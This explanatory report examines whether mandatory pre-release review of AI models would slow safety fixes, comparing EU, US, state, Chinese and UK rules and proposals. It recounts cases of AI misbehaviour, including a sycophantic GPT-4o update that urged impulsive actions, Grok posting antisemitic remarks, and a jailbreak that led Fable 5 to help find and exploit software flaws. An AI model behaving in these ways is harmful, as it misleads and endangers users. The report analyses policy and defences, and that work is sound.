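# Would mandatory pre-release review of AI models slow safety fixes?

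## What a safety fix is and what a review would examine

In a pre-release review, a government body or an appointed third party evaluates an AI model, or an update to one, before users get it. In the United States, AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when a model is ready, and government testing has been voluntary. In 2026, senators, advocacy groups and at least one large AI company proposed making some form of review mandatory.

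Companies keep changing AI models after release to add features, cut costs or repair faults. A safety fix is a change to a deployed AI system meant to stop a known harmful behaviour or a known way around its safeguards. A typical fix blocks a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If a review law covers updates as well as new models, a company may have a fix ready but be unable to release it, but if the law exempts updates, companies can alter a reviewed model in ways that no reviewer has seen.

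### The parts of a deployed system

A chatbot includes a model and other components that affect what users can do with it. The model consists of weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets through training and that determine how the model responds. The company puts a system prompt, a set of written instructions, before every conversation. Smaller automated systems called classifiers check requests or answers and block harmful ones. Routing software chooses which of several models handles a request. Tool access determines what the model can do beyond writing text, such as searching the web or running code.

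*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how AI companies disclose changes, distinguishes the "model layer", which contains the weights, from the "system layer", which contains the prompts, classifiers, routing and tools. Changes to the system layer can alter behaviour considerably without changing the weights. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two of the company's products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

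### Kinds of fix

Each part has its own kinds of fixes, which differ widely in effort and side effects. The figures below are rough and assume that the company runs the system on its own computers.

| Fix | Work | Undoing it | How much behaviour it can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the system prompt | Hours; no training | Restore the old text | Any conversation, often unpredictably |
| Retraining a classifier | Days to weeks | Switch the old classifier back on | Requests on or near the blocked topic |
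| Further training of the weights | Weeks or more, with much computing | Return to the old weights and lose every other gain | Potentially every answer |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Hours to days | Reinstall the newer version | Everything the update had changed |
| Restricting access to users or tools | Hours | Lift the restriction | Only the users or tools concerned |
| Withdrawal | Hours | Relaunch | All use stops |

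OpenAI went through several of these fixes in one week of 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, with possible consequences for mental health. The first repair was a prompt edit, which an OpenAI employee said the company had rolled out overnight. The software developer Simon Willison recorded that remark and compared the prompts before and after the edit, finding that the old one had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. The edit was evidently not enough, because on 28 April OpenAI began a rollback to an earlier version. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes the company's chief executive,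 Sam Altman, as reporting the next day that the rollback was complete for free users and still under way for paying ones. The rollback only restored an earlier version, so for a lasting repair OpenAI planned to change both its training techniques and its system prompts, according to its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Training is the slow part of a fix. OpenAI updates a model by taking a base model and training it further on a broad set of ideal responses, according to the company's explanation quoted in Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The same weights produce every answer, so training aimed at one behaviour can shift others. Engineers call it a regression when something that worked before an update is worse after it. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) adds that retraining needs large amounts of computing and data and long rounds of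 checking, which makes it poorly suited to frequent small repairs.

They propose one that takes fewer resources. Their patch is a short string of learned numbers that the system places in front of every input, leaving the weights unchanged. They train it to imitate the answers of a safer model, then refine it on pairs of better and worse answers. The patch added 0.003% to the number of parameters in Llama-2, an openly available model from Meta. In tests on toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests, the patched models came close to the safer models they imitated. A plain written instruction to "generate safe responses" barely reduced toxicity. The models were small and are now old, so this result may understate what a prompt edit can do today, but it fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o.

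Classifiers fall between these extremes. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding.

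Two months later the company made the opposite change to another Fable 5 classifier, narrowing a safeguard that had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define what the classifier should catch, took comments from experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result. Biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The work was much the same as for widening a safeguard, so a regulator who knew only that a company had retrained a classifier could not tell whether the safeguard had become narrower or wider.

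Restricting access to a model or withdrawing it needs no new engineering, so these are the quickest ways to stop a harm. They are also the bluntest, because they can block legitimate use along with misuse. On 12 June 2026 the US government, having learned of the Amazon finding, barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order forced the company to disable both models for all customers, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone for nineteen days, until 1 July.

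Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall those copies or repair them centrally. Classifiers and system prompts on the developer's own servers do not protect a copy that runs elsewhere. Arif and colleagues designed their patch for customers to apply themselves, which helps customers who want a safer model but does not stop a user who prefers the unsafe one from leaving it off. In a short forum post, *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) argues that better safeguards on future models may not undo the spread of dangerous capabilities already released. Review before the first release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a mistake is permanent. A delay to later fixes matters less, since those fixes reach only the people who choose to install them.

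### What a reviewer would examine

A reviewer can measure what a new model can do and attack its safeguards to see whether they hold. Anthropic has promised the US government early access for both purposes to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair.

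A fix calls for narrower tests. The reviewer needs to know whether the reported behaviour has stopped, whether a slightly different prompt brings it back, and whether harmless requests still get proper answers. *PatchBench* (2026) is a benchmark for the last two questions. It covers activation patching, a repair that alters a model's internal signals while it runs. It starts from 400 jailbreaks that researchers confirmed by hand on the specific model being repaired. For each jailbreak, it tests close harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and harmless prompts with similar wording. Standard jailbreak scores measure a model's overall safety and can miss both kinds of failure.

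The reviewer also has to know that the system being tested is the one users get. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies they examined, all of which sell access to their models, published enough for an outsider to confirm this. A government with legal powers could demand unpublished information, but if it doesn't, a favourable review may describe a system that has since changed.

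### Degrees of review

The lightest requirement a government can impose before a release is that a company publish its safety practices or test results. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of roughly this type, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, has been in place for a year, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines the choices the state now faces in carrying it out.

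Under a notification rule, a developer must tell the regulator about a change but doesn't have to wait for an answer. Anthropic has voluntarily promised something close to this. It says it will inform the government when it finds a significant jailbreak and share the new safeguard for independent testing.

The next form of review lets the government test a model but not block its release. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 allows the government to test the most capable models before release if their makers agree. Tom's Hardware reported that the government would ask for access up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft of the order. The order states that it creates no mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). OpenAI wants CAISI's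 testing of the most powerful models to be compulsory, according to The Decoder.

Under approval, the strictest degree, a release cannot go ahead until the reviewer agrees. Some current proposals come close to this. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before use or deployment and ban the most dangerous systems. In September, before any text was public, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a bill under negotiation in the Senate would let the government block certain models it judges unsafe, with a right of challenge in federal court. A power to block is less strict than an approval requirement because a company can release its model if an understaffed regulator does not act, whereas a company that needs approval must keep waiting.

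How long review delays a safety fix depends on the degree of review and on the trigger, the wording in a rule that determines which changes must be reviewed. Suppose a company learns of a jailbreak on the first of the month and has a tested classifier ready on the fifteenth. If the rule requires only notification, the company ships the classifier that day, and the exposure window, the time between discovering a flaw and protecting users from it, is two weeks. If the rule requires approval with a 30-day review, the window is more than six weeks. But if approval applies only to new models, the company can still ship on the fifteenth. Evaluation without a veto can cause the same delay as approval if the law requires the company to submit each update 30 days before release. For a sound fix, the mandatory wait matters more than the veto. The legal wording of triggers is often vague about whether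 updates are covered.

### The two worries

Critics of review fear that users will stay exposed while a finished fix waits for approval. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one in active use against a power grid, Anthropic intends to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. An approval rule that covered updates and made no exceptions would forbid that. Even a proposal for waiting periods makes an exception for emergencies. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies test each new model for at least 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, before using it even internally, but it lets an auditor release a named version early in an emergency, for instance when a newly patched model could counter one that is already causing damage. The harm from waiting depends on the flaw. In the Fable 5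 case, every other model that Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, so by the company's account a few more weeks of exposure would have given attackers little. Delay could do more harm if a jailbreak unlocked abilities found nowhere else, and any comparison of harms has to account for such cases.

The opposite worry is that an unreviewed fix may do harm, or may include changes that are not fixes. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was not a safety fix, but it shows that a faulty update can pass a company's own checks and reach many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Companies are also not always open about what they change. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had quietly altered its coding tool, Claude Code, in ways that developers said made it worse, and that the company later apologised for its handling of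 Fable 5 safeguards that users could not see. Only two of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample explicitly flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. The Future Society, a non-profit, studied 143 changelogs from five developers for *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*. It judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% concentrated on safety and security. The test behind the first figure is broad enough to count the launch of an app on a new type of phone, and the data end in January 2025. The second figure is more useful for drafting a rule. If safety fixes are that small a share of updates, a law could treat them leniently and still review nearly everything else, provided the regulator can tell real fixes from updates that are only labelled as fixes.

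## Which AI rules would catch a safety fix

Besides the trigger and the degree of review, a rule's time limits and exceptions affect how soon a safety fix can be released. A time limit can cap the wait, provided the rule also specifies what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. In some licensing systems a missed deadline counts as approval, while in others the applicant keeps waiting. An exception can let urgent changes go ahead before approval.

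The rules differ most in what triggers a review. Some depend on an event, such as the launch of a new model, and some on how much a change alters the product or whether it affects compliance with other rules. Others depend on the computing power used in training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that regulators might eventually authorise the deployment of models trained with computing power above a set threshold. Belfield argued that the burden would be light because only a few companies can train such models, and only once or twice a year. That argument doesn't apply to updates, which are far more frequent. Retraining a classifier takes a tiny fraction of the computing power of a large training run, so it would never cross the threshold by itself. But Belfield's regulator would judge the model together with its "deployment mitigations",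 which include classifiers. A company that later changed a classifier would be running a system the regulator had not authorised, and Belfield doesn't specify whether that would be allowed.

To compare the regimes on a single case, suppose a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers learns of a jailbreak and retrains a classifier to block it, without changing the model's weights. Anthropic did roughly this with Fable 5 in June 2026.

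### European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding tools. A system is high-risk because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants or working as part of a medical device. An ordinary chatbot falls under the general-purpose rules, while a recruitment tool built on the same model falls under the stricter high-risk rules.

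Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change counts as one only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

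A recruitment tool might use a classifier to detect hidden instructions in CVs to rank the applicant first. If applicants find a new way to hide them, the provider might retrain the classifier to catch it. The tool's purpose stays the same, but whether its compliance is affected is harder to say, because the Act requires high-risk systems to resist manipulation and retraining improves that resistance. The definition of a substantial modification covers any change that affects compliance, without specifying whether the effect must be negative, so a cautious lawyer could count the improvement as one.

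The provider needs no new assessment if the first one already describes how the provider will retrain the classifier and which tests each version must pass, because the change then counts as planned. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes the assessment as setting an envelope within which a system can change and still count as the same system. American medical device rules allow something similar through the predetermined change control plan. Article 43(4) also expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation, but its wording applies to systems that continue to learn after sale. That may not cover a classifier that engineers retrain offline and then install, so the provider has a stronger case under the definition in Article 3(23) than under the exception.

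For most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out even a full reassessment itself, so the delay is however long it takes to redo its tests and paperwork. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, review some biometric systems and many products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Where a notified body is involved, the Act's requirements can conflict. Article 20 requires a provider with reason to think its system does not comply to take corrective action immediately, but it does not exempt the correction from Article 43(4). If the correction is itself a substantial modification, the provider must both act at once and wait for an assessment, which it can do only by disabling the system until the assessment is finished. Article 46 offers some relief by letting a national authority temporarily allow a system into use before its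 assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. That exception fits an attack on a hospital system much better than a routine jailbreak.

Changes that escape reassessment can still trouble users, which is the main subject of Ferrario and Hatherley's paper. They use "update opacity" to describe cases where a system gives a new answer to an old input and its users cannot tell why. The company may have kept no usable record of the change, or the record may sit in documents that users never see. Users who do have the information may find it too technical or have no time to read it, like a doctor giving emergency care. Announcing every update would make the important ones easy to miss, so they propose thresholds. The largest changes would go back for assessment, and smaller ones would lead to a notice for the people they affect. The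 scheme is conceptual, illustrated with a medical example, but it separates whether a fix needs review from whether users should hear about it, two questions that drafters easily confuse. Programmers who met more false alarms after the June repair to Fable 5 had good reason to want an explanation, whether or not the repair should have needed review.

General-purpose models need no approval before release. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must evaluate their models and reduce the risks. They can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2025. A company that signs the safety chapter gives the European Commission's AI Office a report for each model explaining why its risks are acceptable. The company must revise the report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the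 explanation. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish a new risk assessment and the revised report before users get the change, but it does not have to wait for the AI Office to reply.

This trigger would probably treat Anthropic's two classifier changes of 2026 differently. The June retrain widened a safeguard, which strengthens the case that the risks are acceptable. The jailbreak that prompted it might also have required a revised report, but the company could have written that after shipping the fix. The August retrain narrowed the biology safeguard, on which the case for acceptable risk may have depended, so it could well have required a full reassessment before release. Among the rules now in force, the Code comes closest to distinguishing repairs from changes that loosen safeguards. Its weakness is that the company decides, at least at first, what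 counts as material.

### The American order and framework

The main federal text is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It applies to "covered frontier models", which are models whose ability to carry out cyberattacks or find software flaws passes a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before the models go to "other trusted partners", a group the government helps choose. The 30 days therefore come before the first outside release, which may be some time before the public launch.

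The order doesn't mention updates. Its procedure counts back 30 days from an earlier release to partners, which an update to a chatbot already on sale doesn't have, so on its face the procedure doesn't fit. The trigger is also hard to apply to a classifier. A looser classifier could move the model across the threshold if the classified tests measure the product as users get it, but no classifier change could do so if they measure the model without its safeguards. Companies can learn the result for their own models, but outsiders can't work it out from the order.

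Because everything in the order is voluntary, these gaps delay no one now. They would cause problems if Congress copied the wording into a binding law. Section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, refers to "new AI models, including frontier models". A company could argue from that wording that an update is not a new model and so needs no review. A regulator could respond that the clause protects only new models from mandatory licensing, so updates could still be subject to it.

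Federal agencies had 60 days to design a framework that would set the details. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The next day, officials went through it with leading AI companies. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). The exemption is odd because mistakes in open-weight models are the hardest to repair.

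The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then, more than 25 organisations from left and right had asked for its release. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had shown the framework to a selected group of technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A developer outside that group could not find out whether a fix to a reviewed model should go back to the government. It was also unclear whom to ask, since the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in August that no single department or official was in charge (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

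The strictest federal action of 2026 was the Commerce Department's June export-control directive, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline and had nothing to do with the framework. It was about as severe as a rule on fixes could be, because it set no deadline for a decision and made no exception for a repaired version. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) complains that the administration never explained its decision or listed the changes that had made the model safe. The next company in the same position cannot know what sort of fix would be enough.

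According to the same Yicai report, in late June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request, with officials approving access case by case. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted in the report, sees this as a system of soft compliance in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House identifies a national security risk. If she is right, the "voluntary" label is a poor guide to how long a company might wait, and the lack of a rule for updates matters more than the order's text suggests.

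### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law does not define how much modification is substantial, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

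Letting the company write the definition would be a serious loophole in an approval law, because the company could word it to avoid review. The loophole matters less in a disclosure law, since everyone can read the definition and criticise it. The classifier retrain would probably fall outside the duty, because the classifier is a separate program and the frontier model stays the same. Even if the duty applied, the company could publish the report on the day it shipped the fix. The company must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovery, but it doesn't have to delay the repair to do so.

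New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get powers to check it. The three laws may differ in what they count as a modified model, so a company that sells in all three states has to compare the definitions. None of the laws is built around government permission to release a model. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, as safety fixes illustrate.

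The states' experience also suggests what might pass elsewhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 with rules abroad. It found that the most demanding bills had failed and that those close to what companies already did had become law. A bill that required companies to send every update to a regulator would be among the most demanding.

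### China

Chinese law requires some services to register and also orders them to fix faults promptly. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers the main public chatbots, whose makers complete both steps before launch.

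Under the algorithm rules to which Article 17 refers, a provider has ten working days after a change to the details on file to amend them, so a fix can ship first. Those details include the service's name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment, and retraining a classifier would probably not alter them. Under a technical standard of February 2024, providers should also repeat their own security assessment after an important update. A provider that replaced the underlying model or launched a new service would have more reason to expect a new filing.

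Article 14 of the Interim Measures favours quick fixes. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop the system from producing it, correct the fault by means such as further training, and report to the authorities, with no pause required between the repair and the report. However, illegal content in China includes a good deal of political speech, so many of these repairs would not be safety fixes in the sense used here.

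### United Kingdom

Britain has no law on the safety of frontier models (the most capable ones), but its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with their makers. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for binding rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee identified ten gaps in British law but did not list updates among them. The gaps include a lack of safety evidence before release and a lack of legal powers to gain access to models and to restrict or halt deployment.

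Two of the committee's other ideas would still affect fixes. It suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would give them a legal reason to ship fixes quickly. If Parliament also required approval for updates, a company could violate that requirement by shipping a fix early or breach its duty to prevent harm while waiting for approval, much as in the European case. The committee also asks for stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, which would put the closest scrutiny on open-weight models, the reverse of the reported American exemption.

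In early December the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent researchers to have access to advanced models before commercial release. A day later the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he did so because American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, and if Britain acted alone it could lose access to them, including the tools it needs for its own defence. The government prefers an international agreement, which it hopes to reach through its G20 presidency in 2027.

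Reynolds was talking about access to new models, but the argument is at least as strong for fixes. A foreign company that needed British approval for each update might release the fixed version everywhere else and leave British users on the old one until approval came. A rule that covered only new models would avoid that, although British users could still get new models late.

### Proposals for mandatory review

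Sexton's memo argues for a mandatory review that could block a release. CAISI or a licensed private auditor would decide whether a "new frontier model" was safe before its launch. Fixes to existing models would not trigger this review, and the memo has no rule for updates. But it also calls for oversight to continue after release, and for decisions to be time-bound and reversible. If a clearance expired after, say, a year, even an unchanged model would need another review, and a company with a fix ready near the end of that year might consider holding it for the review. A law like this would need to state that companies may fix a cleared model while its clearance lasts.

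In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than most of the industry when he published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, alongside a legislative proposal from the company. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wants mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a legal power for the government to block or deter dangerous deployments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the plan to aviation regulation because the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, gives the evaluator no power to block deployments.

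Anthropic's (2026) proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Whether it would catch a fix depends on the meaning of "deployment". The classifier retrain would need testing, and the government could block it, if the word includes any new version of the product, but not if it means only putting a model on the market. A drafter has a reason to choose the narrow meaning, because the government could also reverse a deployment and so could still act against a bad fix after it shipped. An earlier federal proposal from Anthropic was clearer on this point. It asked companies to publish test results at deployment and to update them if they "substantially modified" a model, which is close to the wording California adopted.

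By November, Amodei (2026) had also proposed limits on the pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation that would add these limits while keeping testing and auditing. It would also place outside evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's, which Anthropic has begun to do voluntarily. These evaluators could examine a fix while engineers were still building it. That would be an advantage over sending a finished fix to an agency, if the law also gave the evaluators authority to approve it.

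Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Under the FRONTIER Act, as Sexton describes it, licensed private auditors would check companies' safety claims, and an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order. Sexton criticizes both bills because neither requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should be blocked. That omission helps safety fixes, because they would not have to wait for approval. But an emergency order could still delay a fix if it suspended a model without saying how a repaired version could return, as the June directive did.

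By contrast, the AI Threat Prevention Act requires testing before use or deployment. Opponents will first ask whether that includes the use of an updated system. The Senate bill reported in September would delay a fix only if the government used its power to block.

Castro makes the fullest case against approval in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Castro argues that companies develop models in months while federal reviews take years, citing safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years. Castro also argues that approval would give politicians leverage over companies they dislike, and that foreign models would remain available online to anyone wanting to misuse them. Castro would expand CAISI's budget and keep its testing voluntary.

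Castro doesn't mention safety fixes, which is surprising, because they would strengthen the argument. A late launch loses a company money and makes users wait for a better product, whereas a late fix leaves people exposed to the flaw for longer. The concern about government leverage would also grow, because approving every update gives a government many more chances to apply pressure than approving a model once. However, the aircraft figure is for the review of a whole new design, so it doesn't show how long the review of a small change would take. Most of Castro's argument is about the approval of new models, and a law limited to those would not apply to fixes.

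### One retrained classifier under each regime

The table shows how the rules and proposals above would apply to retraining the classifier. In the first row, the classifier is part of a high-risk system such as the recruitment tool; in the others, it protects a general chatbot.

| Regime | Does the retrain trigger review? | What the company must do | Wait for an outside decision |
|---|---|---|---|
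| EU, high-risk system | No, if the first assessment planned for it; arguably yes if not | A new conformity assessment | None for self-assessment; otherwise until the notified body finishes |
| EU, Code of Practice | Probably not, because the safeguard gets stronger | Revise the model report if the jailbreak undermined it | None |
| US order and framework | The order is silent on updates; the framework was unpublished in September | Nothing compulsory | None required |
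| US export-control directive | At the government's discretion | Satisfy the government | No fixed limit; Fable 5 was offline for nineteen days |
| California | Probably not, because the model itself is unchanged | At most, publish a report on release | None |
| New York and Illinois | Depends on each law's definitions | Disclosure, as in California | None |
| China | Only if the details on file change | Amend the filing within ten working days after the change | None |
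| UK, current law | No | Nothing | None |
| UK, committee's report | Updates are not among its ten gaps | Depends on the law that follows | Depends on the law that follows |
| Sexton's proposal | No rule for updates; the trigger is a new model | Continuing oversight after release | None, unless a clearance has expired |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Depends on the meaning of "deployment" | Testing, if the retrain counts | Possible, since the government could block it |
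| FRONTIER Act | No decision before release | Cooperate with auditors | None, unless an emergency order applies |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Depends on whether an updated system counts as a new use or deployment | Independent testing, if it does | Until testing ends |
| Castro's alternative | No | Voluntary testing | None |

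## How quickly AI companies ship safety fixes now

How much a review rule would slow safety fixes depends partly on how long companies take without one. A company can usually limit the harm within hours if it can switch something off or restore an earlier version. A lasting repair takes from a day to several weeks, and some reported flaws have gone unfixed for months.

### From report to protection

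A fix goes through up to six steps, though in an emergency a company may skip some or do several at once. The times below are rough estimates drawn from the cases in this section.

| Step | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A user, a researcher or the company's own monitoring flags a problem | Hours to days after a visible failure; much longer for a hidden flaw |
| Confirmation | Staff reproduce the problem and judge its severity | Hours |
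| Interim measure | The company edits a prompt, disables a feature or blocks a wide range of requests | Hours |
| Lasting fix | Engineers retrain a classifier or the model, or rewrite faulty code | A day to several weeks |
| Internal testing | Staff check that the fix works and look for regressions | Hours if automated, longer with human testers |
| Staged rollout | The company extends the fix to all users | One or two days |

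During the confirmation step, a company decides how urgently to handle the remaining steps. AI companies have no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, so Anthropic began drafting one in June 2026 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak with a low score could wait a long time for a fix. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks, and it sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, so that a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin.

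Companies can use a broad interim safety measure while they develop a more precise one. Fable 5 launched with a broad block on biology questions, which stayed in place while staff refined the classifier. Anthropic estimates that finishing this work first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. A company can repair a released model the same way, by blocking a whole topic today and spending the next month working out which questions to allow again. If a review rule let companies take interim measures at once, users would be protected during the review, but they would have to put up with the crude version for longer.

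### GPT-4o, Grok and Fable 5

OpenAI took about five days to release and fully reverse the sycophantic GPT-4o update. By OpenAI's account, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night and began rolling back the update on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

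The update had passed OpenAI's own checks. Before a release, the company runs automated tests, has experts try the model by hand, checks for dangerous answers and gives the new version to a small group of users. Some experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because the automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the model. It later suspected that several changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, had together caused the sycophancy. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

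OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics were good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. These steps should catch more faulty updates, but they add to testing time. A careful company therefore takes time to test a finished update before releasing it, even with no regulator involved.

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, had a more obvious failure to deal with in July 2025. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), dates the faulty update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update accidentally brought back old instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Staff noticed the next morning, and xAI disabled the chatbot 16 hours after the update. Engineers then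 experimented with the instructions until they found the lines responsible, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". They removed the old code and restructured the system. xAI had frozen Grok's account on X on Tuesday and restored it on Saturday, according to Dataconomy (2025).

A prompt edit of a few lines caused the episode, so a rule that exempted prompt edits because they are small would have exempted that edit. But prompt edits are among the quickest fixes. The same month, xAI used one to stop its new model, Grok 4, from looking up the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's founder, before answering controversial questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes the new instruction, which tells the model to rely on its own independent analysis.

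Anthropic decided to change Fable 5's safeguards within a day of launch. The model came out on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that weakened its answers to requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and the next day Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company would make the safeguards visible. Starting that week, flagged requests would openly go to the less capable Opus 4.8, though part of the change for software developers would come a few days later. Fable 5 already handled cybersecurity and biology requests this way, which probably made the switch easier.

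The change was meant to tell users about a safeguard rather than stop a harmful behaviour, so it was not strictly a safety fix. But Anthropic's explanation, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, shows that a company may give up transparency for speed. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be more robust, which takes time. Anthropic had chosen hidden safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and ship them sooner. It called this the wrong tradeoff and, as Goldman reported, warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

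The GPT-4o and Grok failures were unusually easy to stop because recent changes had caused them, and the companies could undo those changes. A jailbreak often exploits a weakness the model has had since launch, so there is no safe version to restore. The company has to build a new defence or withdraw the product until it has one. Anthropic announced its classifier against the Amazon technique on 30 June, 18 days after the government's order took Fable 5 offline. Those 18 days also included work with officials to review the evidence, so they don't show how long the engineering took.

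### Retraining a classifier from a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defence could learn to block a new type of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples. They ran six known types of attack against three models, including GPT-4o. For each type, they had another language model write 1,000 imitations of the successful attacks that the defence was allowed to see, aiming them at different harmful requests. They then retrained a classifier on the originals, the imitations and a set of harmless prompts.

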